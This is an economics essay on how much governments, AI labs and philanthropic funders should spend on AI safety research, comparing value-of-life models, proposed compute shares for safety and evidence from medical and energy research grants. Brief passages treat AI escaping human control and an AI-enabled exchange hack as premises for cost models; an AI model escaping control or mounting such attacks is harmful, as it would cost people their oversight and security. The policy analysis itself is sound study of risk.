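The value-of-life figures come from small risks to individuals, such as car crashes, and may not apply to extinction. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked at what governments have spent on defense against asteroids, which can also kill everyone. NASA showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's path, and Chevalier guesses that its efforts halved the risk. By her estimate, this lowered the chance that an asteroid destroys the American population within ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of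 $3 billion.

That is about 4,000 lives saved on average, at about $750,000 each. The comparable value in the AI model is $7.5 million, ten times as much. If Americans were willing to pay only $750,000 per life to prevent extinction by AI, the risk would have to exceed about 24 percent for the baseline programme to be worthwhile.

People may care about a risk even when spending on it is low. In a 2023 survey, only 9 percent of American adults said NASA should not defend against asteroids. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge whether spending on a very unlikely risk is adequate, and this is harder for AI because even experts disagree about the probability. She accepts the argument that society should invest significantly against AI risk. Her figures are evidence of what governments will pay, which a value of life taken from road safety may predict poorly.

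Asteroid defense also illustrates free-riding. Nearly all the money comes from the United States and Europe, although everyone benefits from a deflected asteroid. Other countries can free-ride on alignment research in the same way if its results are public. Chevalier adds the more worrying possibility that if the United States slows its own AI development, other countries may speed theirs up and undo some of the gain.

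Counting future people raises the best level of spending. Jones considers a case where the present generation cares about one future generation of its own size. He values a newborn's life at twice that of an average living American, so the total at stake triples, and the best share of GDP in the draft rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. When the cost is counted for ten years, the best share rises from zero to about 2.7 percent, so a modest concern for descendants is enough to justify some spending at a 1 percent risk.

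Foreign aid is another measure of altruism, since rich countries give up a little income to save strangers abroad. Preventing extinction would save those strangers too, so a country that values them enough to send aid should count them when it decides what to spend on AI safety. Counting them raises the model's rough estimate from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 4 percent, or from 0.18 to 0.4 percent a year after the correction for years.

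Shulman and Thornley also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue for spending more on preventing catastrophes. They don't want governments to rely on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, because one well-known longtermist argument implies that people today should make extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Giving enough weight to future people can justify almost any budget.

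None of these adjustments is enough for a foundation to decide what to spend. Valuing a life at $10 million is right for a government, which weighs safety against its citizens' consumption. But a foundation weighs safety against other charitable uses of the same money, and the best health charities save a life for around $5,000. A programme that lowers extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion if we count only 340 million Americans at $10 million each, but $4 billion if we count all 8 billion people at $5,000 each.

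The foundation's ceiling is about 85 times lower, even though it counts everyone alive. AI safety can therefore be worth 1 percent of GDP to taxpayers even if an additional philanthropic dollar does more good in malaria prevention. Both can be true whenever people spend much more on their own comfort than on saving strangers' lives.

### How much risk is worth accepting

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider two responses to a dangerous technology, spending on safety and refusing to build it. P(doom) is the probability that AI causes human extinction. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and faces AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The planner must decide how much extinction risk to tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much to pay to avoid that risk.

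They find that the planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even when catastrophe is unlikely. If nothing can eliminate the risk, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in safety and alignment research.

The result depends heavily on how much well-being people gain from becoming extremely rich. In an earlier calculation in Jones's slides, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of income always adds the same amount of well-being, people should accept a 33 percent chance of extinction, because the possible gains have no upper limit. If well-being approaches a ceiling as income rises, the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less, because people who already live comfortably would gain too little from even a hundredfold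 increase in income to justify a larger risk of death.

Growiec and Prettner assume such a ceiling in their main case. Without one, the benefits of abundance can outweigh the danger, although the planner would still pay a considerable amount to reduce it. The ceiling is the more believable assumption for ordinary consumption, but it is less obviously right for health. In the slides, even cautious people accept a risk of about 25 percent if AI also halves death rates, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as dying because of AI.

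These thresholds concern how much society should be willing to pay for safety. To conclude that society underinvests in research, we also need to know how much research spending would reduce the risk. Suppose the planner would give up a tenth of all consumption to make AI safe, but research cannot make it safe at that price. The planner should then delay or abandon the technology instead of spending the money. A high value on avoiding extinction supports research and restraint equally until someone estimates what each achieves.

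### When a funder should spend

Philanthropists also have to decide when to spend, because money they do not spend this year earns interest and can pay for work later. The GDP models leave this out. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI's arrival goes well but does not know when it will arrive.

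Each year the funder divides its money among research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Spending on research and influence builds up a stock of each, and together these stocks determine how well prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparation increases, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A poor funder may do best to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve, while a rich one should start spending to reach it immediately.

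The model includes two kinds of diminishing returns. Within a year, each additional dollar buys less research than the last, so a sudden rush of money is wasteful. Over the years, research can also become cheaper or more expensive as the stock of past research grows. It becomes cheaper if earlier results open up problems that many people can work on separately, and more expensive if progress depends on a few hard problems that only a few people can solve or if newcomers need longer to catch up. This is the closest any of these models comes to representing absorptive capacity.

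Using their best guesses for the inputs, Cook and Corlouer recommend that the funder spend between 5 and 35 percent of its capital each year during the 2020s. They thought the actual rate in 2022 was at most 3 percent. They recommend the highest rate if AGI is likely to arrive around 2030 and making it safe is hard. If safety is equally hard but AGI is more likely to arrive around 2050, the best rate is only 5 or 6 percent, because savings have time to grow. The best rate is also higher when returns to spending diminish more slowly.

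The model also recommends faster spending, compared with a middle case, both when many people can do research in parallel and when research must proceed one step at a time. The second result surprised the model's developers, who left it for later work. Until someone explains it, the model is a weak guide to how a shortage of experienced researchers should affect the pace of funding.

Its figures for different starting budgets are more useful here because they show the marginal return. The funder begins with $4 billion and a score of 0.317, which is roughly its probability of success. Ten percent more money raises the score to 0.332, so the elasticity is a little under 0.5. Ten times as much money raises it to 0.668. The first extra $400 million adds 1.5 percentage points, or nearly 4 points per billion dollars, while the full extra $36 billion adds an average of about 1 point per billion.

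This pattern follows from the curves that Cook and Corlouer chose, and they urge users to replace the model's inputs. They also keep the rate of diminishing returns fixed over time and only crudely model research funded by others. Both simplifications matter more now than in 2022. Labs fund a large amount of safety work themselves, and philanthropic giving has grown so much that the old 3 percent figure may no longer describe how fast funders spend.

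### The next billion dollars

The main strength of all these models is that they put a dollar value on reducing risk. With Jones's parameter values, and counting only Americans, a reduction of one percentage point in extinction risk ten years from now is worth about $23 trillion today. An extra billion dollars is therefore worth spending if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.00004 percentage points. Anyone with an estimate of a programme's effect on risk can compare it with that threshold, and can adjust the threshold to use a different value of life or to count people in other countries.

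A billion dollars of spending can fail to meet even this seemingly low threshold. If the money raises the pay of researchers who would have done the same work anyway, the risk does not change. If it funds work that mainly makes AI systems more capable, the risk may increase. Jones's curve is built so that every dollar reduces the risk, which rules out both outcomes. Whatever value is placed on a human life, testing whether real spending works that way requires evidence about what researchers do when they receive more money.

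## Proposed shares of AI budgets and compute

Jones starts from the value of a life, but most people who want AI labs to do more safety work instead propose a fifth, a quarter or a third of some total. The totals differ, so a smaller share sometimes means more resources. Hardly any of these shares are based on an estimate of what the research would achieve.

### OpenAI's fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to the problem over four years. OpenAI published no calculation to support the figure. Gan cites the pledge as a forerunner of today's proposals.

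Because the pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured by then", in 2023, the amount is fixed. Its share of the total shrinks as OpenAI buys more chips. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the share would fall to 10 percent after one year, 5 percent after two and a little over 1 percent after four. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the share would be below 0.1 percent after four years.

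OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI later told US senators that it had promised the compute to AI safety work in general, not to that one team.

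OpenAI could still meet the pledge on that reading, since the four years run until July 2027. But safety work in general includes much that OpenAI would have to do anyway to release a product, and the pledge had no schedule and no outside check. This is only one case, but it suggests that a voluntary pledge to spend a set share is worth little unless the lab also says what counts and lets outsiders check.

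### A third of research budgets

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These budgets include salaries but not the cost of serving customers, so they are closer to what a lab's managers divide up than a share of chips is. The target covers more than alignment research, and a lab could meet much of it with work on bias, privacy or misuse.

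The proposed one-third share is a judgment about priorities and isn't derived from a model. Under the simple formula for dividing a budget, it is right only if one percent more safety work adds half as much value as one percent more capability work. If the two add equal value, the share should be half, and if safety work adds a tenth as much, it should be 9 percent.

Two years later, Anthropic devotes 6 percent of its research compute to safety, less than a fifth of the proposed share. Compute is not the same as budget, and safety may well take a larger share of Anthropic's staff, but the gap is too wide for that to explain most of it.

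### Minimum shares set by law

The AI Futures Project made its proposal in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI, meaning to delay when it reaches a given level of ability. One option in the proposal would require each lab to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

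The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent. The group chose that level because little would be lost even if labs secretly spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the compute seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to something like 25 percent. A lab that could not use its allotment could donate it to outside safety nonprofits. The group offered all the percentages as examples and had spent "the better part of a week" on its ideas.

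The group admits that a lab required to publish what its safety compute produces, including code, may keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments so that rivals don't learn them. The lab may then learn less about the systems that matter, because it is studying older ones. The group would therefore let labs hide some details, such as a model's architecture, with an auditor's approval.

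By November, Dean and Larsen, members of the same group, had instead proposed capping capability research and letting labs choose how to use the rest of their compute. In their hypothetical lab, capability work falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to automatic checks for misuse and 7 to research that has little effect on capabilities. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would add about a year before the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. They doubt that a year is enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

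A cap makes sense for people whose main aim is to buy time. It does not determine how much alignment research should happen during that time, and a lab could comply without adding any alignment experiments.

### A quarter, by analogy with nuclear plants

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, does give a reason for the number. The ECI, or Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests of AI models into one score. The strongest public model at the time of the attack described below, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. Labs would commit to a 25 percent share by the time their models reach 205, and to more after that.

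The 25 percent figure is based on nuclear power. Safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital cost at the low end, and ptd takes the midpoint. The trigger point is also based on a nuclear comparison. Chernobyl did about $700 billion of damage, while the costliest AI attack so far, the 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, did $3 billion to $6 billion. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. The 36-point rise from 169 to 205 is about seven doublings, which raises the Binance figure to $440 billion to $880 billion, so an AI attack at 205 could do as much damage as Chernobyl.

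The trigger depends more on the doubling rule than on the damage figures. If the Binance estimate were four times too high, the trigger would move by only 10 points. The doubling rule, which ptd calls heavily simplified, is based on a rough relation between the index and the length of the software tasks that models can complete, and nobody has shown that damage grows at the same rate. If damage doubled every 10 points instead, the trigger would be about 242, well above 210, the level at which AI would beat top experts at nearly everything according to one forecast.

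The analogy behind the 25 percent is even weaker. Safety spending on a nuclear plant goes mostly to equipment that engineers already know how to build, such as cooling systems and containment walls. Regulators decide what a plant must withstand, and the share depends on what it costs to meet those requirements. Alignment researchers are looking for methods that may not exist yet. The nearest AI equivalent of a containment wall is monitoring, or security around the computers that hold the models. The nuclear share, a quarter of construction costs, is reasonable evidence that societies will pay heavily for safety in a dangerous industry, but it doesn't show how many alignment researchers or chips would be useful.

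ptd does not defend 25 percent as sufficient, and says that so little so late "seems like a bad joke" next to other plans. Its purpose is to get labs used to binding commitments with a clear trigger. For that purpose any number that labs would accept may do.

### The same lab under different totals

The proposed shares are hard to compare directly because they refer to different totals, so the table converts them to the same one. Where a proposal does not give its own split between research and other uses, the conversion uses Gan's example of a lab with 55 percent of its compute in research.

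| Proposal or estimate | Safety as a share of all compute | Safety as a share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for a week of July 2026 | 3 percent | 6 percent |
| Gan's lab at the start | 5 percent | 9 percent |
| Dean and Larsen's lab under the cap | 11 percent | 37 percent |
| Bengio and colleagues' third, applied to compute | 18 percent | 33 percent |
| AI Futures Project's later minimum | 25 percent | 83 percent |

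Dean and Larsen's lab would meet the call for a third of research while giving safety only 11 percent of its chips, because the cap shrinks its other research so much. The 25 percent minimum is by far the most demanding of these proposals because its accompanying rule leaves almost nothing for capabilities. ptd's 25 percent would be much less demanding. For Gan's lab, a quarter of all compute is five times the starting amount, while a quarter of research compute is less than three times that amount.

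### Who should give up the compute

Unlike these proposals, Gan's model calculates what society loses when a lab moves chips into safety research, and it is the most direct economic treatment of the problem so far. It covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI beats top experts at almost everything. In the model, a regulator minimizes the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of control over AI, under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise have received in the period (about two months' worth), and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

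AI developers can get extra compute for safety research by using less of it to serve customers, who then get less service until new capabilities arrive, though those capabilities aren't delayed. If developers take the compute from capability research instead, progress slows but customers keep their share.

Slowing capability research gives safety researchers longer to learn before each more dangerous model arrives, but the lab also spends more months running models that could escape its control. In Gan's main scenario the first effect is much larger, so taking a percentage point of compute from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than taking it from customers.

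Taking compute from capability research may also reduce service more than taking it from customers. In the model, capability research stops when the period ends, which frees half of the lab's chips. If customers can use all of them, their share of compute rises from 45 to 95 percent, and every week of delay postpones that increase. Taking compute from capability research then yields about a quarter less safety per unit of lost service than taking it from customers. If customers can't use the freed chips, they lose little from a late finish, and taking compute from capability research yields about a third more.

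Taking chips from customers and taking them from capability research are equally good when customers end up with 63.5 percent of compute after the finish. Above that share it is better to take them from customers, and below it from capability research. Gan finds some support for both cases in Anthropic's filing, where the company describes its compute as one interchangeable pool but also warns that some of it might be poorly suited to later needs.

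Several assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Main scenario | 63.5 percent |
| Capability research starts with 65 percent of compute | 97 percent |
| The pace of research barely responds to compute (elasticity 0.3) | 98 percent |
| The pace rises in proportion to compute (elasticity 1) | 41 percent |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116 percent |
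| Extra service loses its value faster | 240 percent |
| Extra service loses its value more slowly | 43 percent |
| The period lasts 9 or 36 months | 61 percent |
| Full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75 | 63.5 percent |

Customers can never have more than 95 percent of compute, because 5 percent goes to safety. If a threshold is above 95 percent, the chips should therefore come from capability research whatever happens afterwards. Each further percentage point of service that customers lose hurts them more than the last, so beyond a loss of about 30 percent, taking chips from capability research does less harm in every case.

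Gan applies the rule to Anthropic, where at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That exceeds 64 percent, the share of capability research above which extra safety compute should come from capability work. But the 73 percent includes free users and existing safety research, so capability research alone could be below 64 percent. The result is still useful for designing a minimum share, because the AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum for customers protects the same people Gan would protect at a lab like Anthropic.

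### The case for spending early

The timing of safety compute matters about as much as its source. With a constant share, the 11.5 percent limit allows 14.8 percent of compute to go to safety, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. A rule that starts at 26 percent and later drops back to 5 percent costs customers the same and lowers the chance to 52 percent. A rule that adjusts the share in twelve steps, starting with more than a third of all compute in safety research, lowers it to 51 percent.

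Early safety work protects against more of the danger than later work. Diverting compute from customers also hurts them less early on, because the lab has fewer chips and its models are weaker.

The early stage takes up most of the period. Progress in the model speeds up towards the end, so the lab needs about 12 of its 18 months to cover the first 30 percent of the distance. The rule that starts at 26 percent keeps the share at that level for all 12 months.

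The AI Futures Project appears to take the opposite view. It criticises constant limits on capability research because most of the extra time they create comes while models are still fairly weak. It would rather slow down late, when the danger is greatest and stronger AI systems can help with alignment research. The two views are partly compatible, because a lab can build up safety knowledge early and slow its capability work late. The remaining disagreement depends on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety work is as productive at the start as at the end. He shows that its productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the period before raising safety compute relative to customers' compute could make sense. AI already does a good deal of research, so a rise of that size is quite possible.

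### What the 51 percent rests on

Gan assumed both the starting risk and how much safety research reduces it, and the fall from 75 to 51 percent follows from those assumptions. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and said it was highly uncertain. The same rule would reduce a starting risk of 10 percent to 5 percent, and one of 5 percent to under 3 percent.

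Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the same example. The AI Futures Project supposed that outside assessors with the power to hold labs to a risk limit could bring the 75 percent down to about 40. Such a regime would do many things besides research, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. But Gan treats the whole drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and works out how productive the research must be to produce it. He acknowledges that this is a modelling choice.

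The model makes safety research very productive. Danger falls as e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A lab that consistently devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety adds 0.086 to S every month, which halves all later danger about every eight months. No measurement of alignment research supports or rules out such a rate.

The conclusion changes if safety research is less productive. In Gan's equations, if the research is half as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, a constant safety share of 14.8 percent leaves the risk at 66 percent instead of 58. If the research is a tenth as productive, the risk is still 73 percent, so customers give up two months of service to reduce the risk by only two percentage points.

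Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, perhaps because the most advanced AI is still under control and helps to align its successors. When Gan drops this assumption, the probability of catastrophe is 99 percent under a constant rule with the same limit on lost service.

The model also doesn't choose the safety share. The 11.5 percent limit on lost service is a setting, and the 14.8 percent follows from it. Other limits give other shares, all with capability research held at 50 percent of compute:

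| Safety share of all compute | Service customers lose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0 | 75 percent |
| 15 percent | 11.5 percent | 58 percent |
| 25 percent | 25 percent | 46 percent |
| 31 percent | 34.5 percent | 41 percent |
| 46 percent | 69 percent | 31 percent |

The row for 25 percent applies Gan's equations to the share that appears in many proposals. Each additional point of compute lowers the risk by about 1.8 points between 5 and 15 percent, but by only about 0.65 between 31 and 46 percent, where it also takes more AI services away from customers. Even the last row would be worthwhile to anyone who believed the inputs, since customers would give up another third of AI services for a year and a half and the chance of catastrophe would fall by a further 10 points. In a model like this, the right share depends on how great the danger is and how good the research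 is.

### For and against a fixed share

A mandatory minimum share has two advantages. If only one lab moves a fifth of its compute out of capability research, it gives its rivals a lead, which is one reason a promise like OpenAI's is hard to keep. A minimum that applies to every lab removes much of this problem, at least among labs under the same government. It is also hard to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes, whereas a percentage applies to everyone.

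A fixed share also doesn't require anyone to know in advance how well safety research works. Gan tested constant shares against 13 versions of the technology. In the ten where safety work doesn't improve capabilities, choosing a share in advance added at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk compared with choosing it once the facts were known. In the other three, where safety work does improve capabilities, it added up to 5.9 points. These results give only limited support to fixed shares, because Gan's regulator always has the same amount of service to spend. The test compares ways of spending that amount but doesn't show whether the amount was right.

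The best-known objection is relabelling. A lab that must reach 25 percent has a strong incentive to call borderline projects safety research, and Dean and Larsen warn that this can happen without any intent to deceive. They propose that labs publish descriptions of about 30 projects, chosen at random from those the labs classified as harmless. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) adds the more basic problem that a lab can break almost any limit by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could let auditors hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of total compute, the error would exceed an entire 5 percent minimum but would be tolerable for a 25 percent minimum.

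Auditors can at least look for relabelling. It is harder to stop a lab from filling its quota with genuine safety work of little value. A quota based on compute favours projects that use many chips. A theoretical result or a careful study of a small model would hardly count towards the minimum, while an expensive training run with a modest safety purpose would count in full. A quota based on budget avoids this bias, but auditors would find salaries and overheads harder to assign than chip hours.

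Fixed shares also don't depend on how much the field can use. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Twenty-five percent of that is about $2.5 billion, more than seven times the rough estimate of $330 million for its safety compute. If its spending keeps quadrupling every year, the same share would be about $10 billion a quarter a year later. The number of people who can design worthwhile alignment experiments will not quadruple in a year, so the required minimum would soon exceed what they could use unless AI systems took over much of the work.

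Gan's model is no help here because it includes chips but no people. His best rule raises safety research from 5 percent of compute to more than a third on the first day. Square-root returns make each chip less productive after such a jump, but the lab in the model has no trouble finding useful experiments to run. If finding them were hard, the best plan would be to start building up staff and projects well before the 18 months begin, and the initial jump would be smaller.

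A 2026 report by IFP, an American think tank, proposes shifting resources according to danger and names no percentage. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and encourage labs to move people and compute out of them once they pass a threshold. The freed resources could go to safety research, to protecting society against AI-enabled attacks, or to putting existing AI to wider use. This avoids paying for safety research before it is needed, but it also delays the money until the danger is present, which is late because safety researchers take years to train.

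The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk itself, for example to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per month, and let each lab find the cheapest way to stay below it. A lab could do more research, monitor its models more closely or slow down. But the group concedes that a monthly limit gives labs little reason to fund alignment research that takes several years to produce results. A minimum research share could support that work, and it would not need to be large. Starting with a low minimum for this purpose and raising it only when the research is producing results is more defensible than going straight to 25 percent, though regulators would have to be able to tell when that is happening.

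## Grant studies: what extra research money buys

Gan and Jones both had to assume how much safety a research dollar buys. Economists have measured something similar in medicine and energy by counting the extra papers, patents and sales that follow when a scientist, a company or a research area receives more money. The results vary widely. A $1.7 million grant to an American medical scientist led to about one extra paper, while a $150,000 grant to a small energy company more than tripled its patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI safety grants in 2025 or since, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

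### Separating money from merit

Scientists who win grants publish more than scientists who don't, but reviewers try to pick the strongest applicants, who would have published more anyway. If winners publish 20 papers in five years and losers publish 12, talent alone could explain the difference.

One solution is to compare only the applicants close to the cutoff, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a funder ranks 100 applications and has money for 20. The applicants in 20th and 21st place are probably about equally good, but only one of them gets a grant. If the funded and unfunded applicants differ in what they do afterwards across many such pairs, the money is the likely cause. These applicants are also the right ones to study when a funder is considering a bigger budget, because the next grant would go to number 21.

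The method works only if nobody can manipulate the cutoff. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, describes a programme that meets this condition. Officials rank the companies in each competition, about 11 on average, without knowing how many will win, and a separate office decides the number. Many other funders let staff pass over a high-ranked applicant for a lower one. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of a training programme for young medical researchers, warns that the cutoff method doesn't fit many systems of science funding. The warning would apply to any alignment funder whose staff choose grants case by case.

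The other solution is to find changes in funding unrelated to how promising the research is, such as those caused by a state government's bonus for local companies or a quirk in how an agency ranks applications. Economists can then compare whole areas of research that received more money for such reasons with areas that received less. This includes work by people who never received a grant themselves, which a comparison of individual applicants leaves out.

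### One more grant for one scientist

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest single funder of medical research. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied applications for its standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 7 percent increase over the roughly 14 papers that similar scientists published without one.

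The scientists who lost kept working, and Jacob and Lefgren explain that many of them found money elsewhere. The NIH paid for 28 percent of American medical research in 2008, drug companies for 37 percent and biotechnology companies for 15 percent, with foundations and other government bodies also contributing. The funding gap between winners and losers was therefore less than $1.7 million. If the losers replaced 80 percent of the money, the gap was $340,000, and that was the cost of the extra paper.

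Replacement also means that this result understates what extra money does for a field. When a rejected scientist gets a foundation grant instead, the foundation has less for someone else, who may turn to another funder. Ultimately, the NIH's $1.7 million pays for a project that would otherwise have gone unfunded. That project's papers appear under another scientist's name, so comparing NIH winners with losers doesn't count them.

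### More money for a whole research area

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by measuring whole areas of research. It defines an area as one scientific approach to one disease, such as cell signalling in cancer, in one year. It counts the patents that drug and biotechnology companies filed in or near each area, whether or not the inventors had any connection to the NIH. The average area received $41 million.

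Azoulay and colleagues use a quirk of NIH procedure. About 180 committees, each covering one kind of science, score the applications, and the NIH converts the scores into rankings within each committee. Its 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body, then fund the applications sent to them in order of rank until the money runs out. The study looks at the 25 applications on either side of the funding cutoff. If luck decided which of these won, about half of a research area's applications in this group would be funded. When more than half are, the area gets a windfall. The size of an area's windfall in one year did not predict its windfall the next year or the funding for its other grants, as one would expect if windfalls were due to luck.

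An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three NIH grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 5.3 patents. Dividing an average area's patents by its funding gives a figure to compare it with:

| Patents counted | Per $10 million on average | Per extra $10 million | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
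| Those that cite NIH-funded research | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.72 |
| All those related to the area | 6.1 | 2.7 | 0.44 |

The averages overstate the NIH's contribution, especially in the second row, because companies would have filed some of these patents without any public research. But in both rows an extra dollar produces less than the average dollar.

The elasticity carries over to other fields better than the number of patents does. Most patents draw on several areas, and the table divides credit for each one among them. In a version of the analysis that doesn't use windfalls, Azoulay and colleagues instead give every area full credit. This raises the number of citing patents per extra $10 million from 2.5 to 18.4, but only lowers the elasticity from 0.78 to 0.74. With an elasticity of 0.44, doubling a field's money would raise its output by about 35 percent. That is more than the fifth implied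 by Gan's assumptions, but only about half of the 68 percent implied by Davidson's.

The NIH's money did not simply replace private research, since total patenting would then have stayed the same. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) reports from the same research that companies' own research spending rose. This should somewhat reassure a foundation worried that AI labs will cut their safety work when outsiders do more. But labs have less reason than drug companies to respond by spending more, because a drug company can patent a medicine based on public research, while a lab can seldom sell protection against a catastrophe.

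The study also tests the idea that rejected projects are nearly as good as funded ones, which Jones and Summers used to argue that the marginal return might be close to the average. Among 8,704 funded grants near the funding cutoff, ranking 25 places higher was associated with about 0.2 more papers, compared with an average of 7.3, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers could not tell better projects from worse ones at that point in the list. But across all funded grants, Li and Agha found in 2015 that better scores were associated with better results. A slightly larger budget would therefore fund work about as good as the last grants already funded, while a much larger one would also fund noticeably weaker proposals.

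### First and second awards

The Energy Department's Small Business Innovation Research programme pays small companies to develop new technology. In 2013 a first award paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for a second award of up to $1 million over two years. Howell compared more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013, and counted their patents, giving more weight to those that were later cited more often.

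| | First award | Second award |
|---|---|---|
| Largest amount in 2013 | $150,000 | $1 million |
| Average number of weighted patents | 12 | 20 |
| Increase from winning | about 250 percent | about 100 percent |
| Extra weighted patents per $1 million | about 200 | about 20 |
| Effect on number of employees | 19 percent more | none measurable |
| Effect on revenue | 15 percent more | none measurable |

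The first award produced about ten times as much per dollar as the second, though this ratio is rough. Too few companies applied for second awards to compare those just above and below the cutoff, so Howell compared all winners with all losers, which probably makes the second award look better than it was. However, the first award's effect includes anything the second award added, because only winners of a first award could apply for a second.

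Howell's summary of her own research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, suggests that large grants appeared less effective than small ones because many of the most promising companies didn't apply for them. Almost 40 percent of first-award winners never sought a second award, and many of these had already attracted venture capital. The rules seem to have put them off, because a company could not change its business strategy or be mostly owned by investors.

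Each award a company had already won also reduced the effect of the next one on its patents by 20 percent. If those reductions compound, a company with three earlier awards gets about half the benefit that a first-time winner does. Seven companies had each applied more than 50 times. Among larger companies that won many awards, the grants seem to have replaced private investment that would have come anyway.

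*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) finds that young companies and those with few or no patents gained most. It also finds stronger effects among companies that were short of money. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), reports that winning a first award raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent.

This is encouraging for alignment funders who make small grants to new people and groups. But an energy company that does well with its first $150,000 can ask investors for the next few million, while a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems usually has to return to the same few foundations. A funder who followed the Energy Department results by making many first grants and few renewals could leave good groups without money just as they became productive.

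Competitions also take researchers' time. An application to the Energy Department can take one or two employees two months of full-time work. If all 11 companies in a typical competition put in that much, they would spend 22 to 44 months of labour competing for about $255,000 in first awards. At $10,000 a month, the applications would cost about as much as the grants. Alignment funders would avoid much of this cost by asking for shorter proposals.

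How a funder describes the work it wants can matter as much as the size of the grant. Until 2018, the US Air Force held competitions only on narrow topics, such as finding a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. That year it added open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and three colleagues found that winning an open competition made a company more likely to sell its technology to the military, attract venture capital and file patents, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these. Part of the difference arose because the open competitions attracted newer companies, but companies that entered both kinds also gained more from the open ones. An alignment funder that publishes a detailed list of projects may therefore get less for its money than one that lets researchers suggest their own.

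### Benefits to people without a grant

Howell's figures include only what the recipients themselves did. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) also counts patents by others, which makes the same Energy Department programme look much more productive. Some states add a bonus of 25 to 100 percent to a local company's federal award, so a technology gets extra money when the companies working on it happen to be in generous states. Myers and Lanahan compare the wording of award topics with that of patents to find which technologies each award could have helped. The National Academies note that this method can pick up benefits to inventors outside the programme.

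For every patent by a grant recipient, other people produced three more. About 60 percent of the additional patents were in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from the one the grant was for. Similarly, Azoulay and colleagues found that half of the patents resulting from NIH money were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. Counting only what grant recipients achieved toward their stated goals would miss most of the benefit.

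Published alignment research can spread in the same way, but some people will use it to make AI systems more capable. In the energy studies, every extra patent counts as a gain, but an alignment funder would want to know which of those three outside results made AI safer and which only made it more capable.

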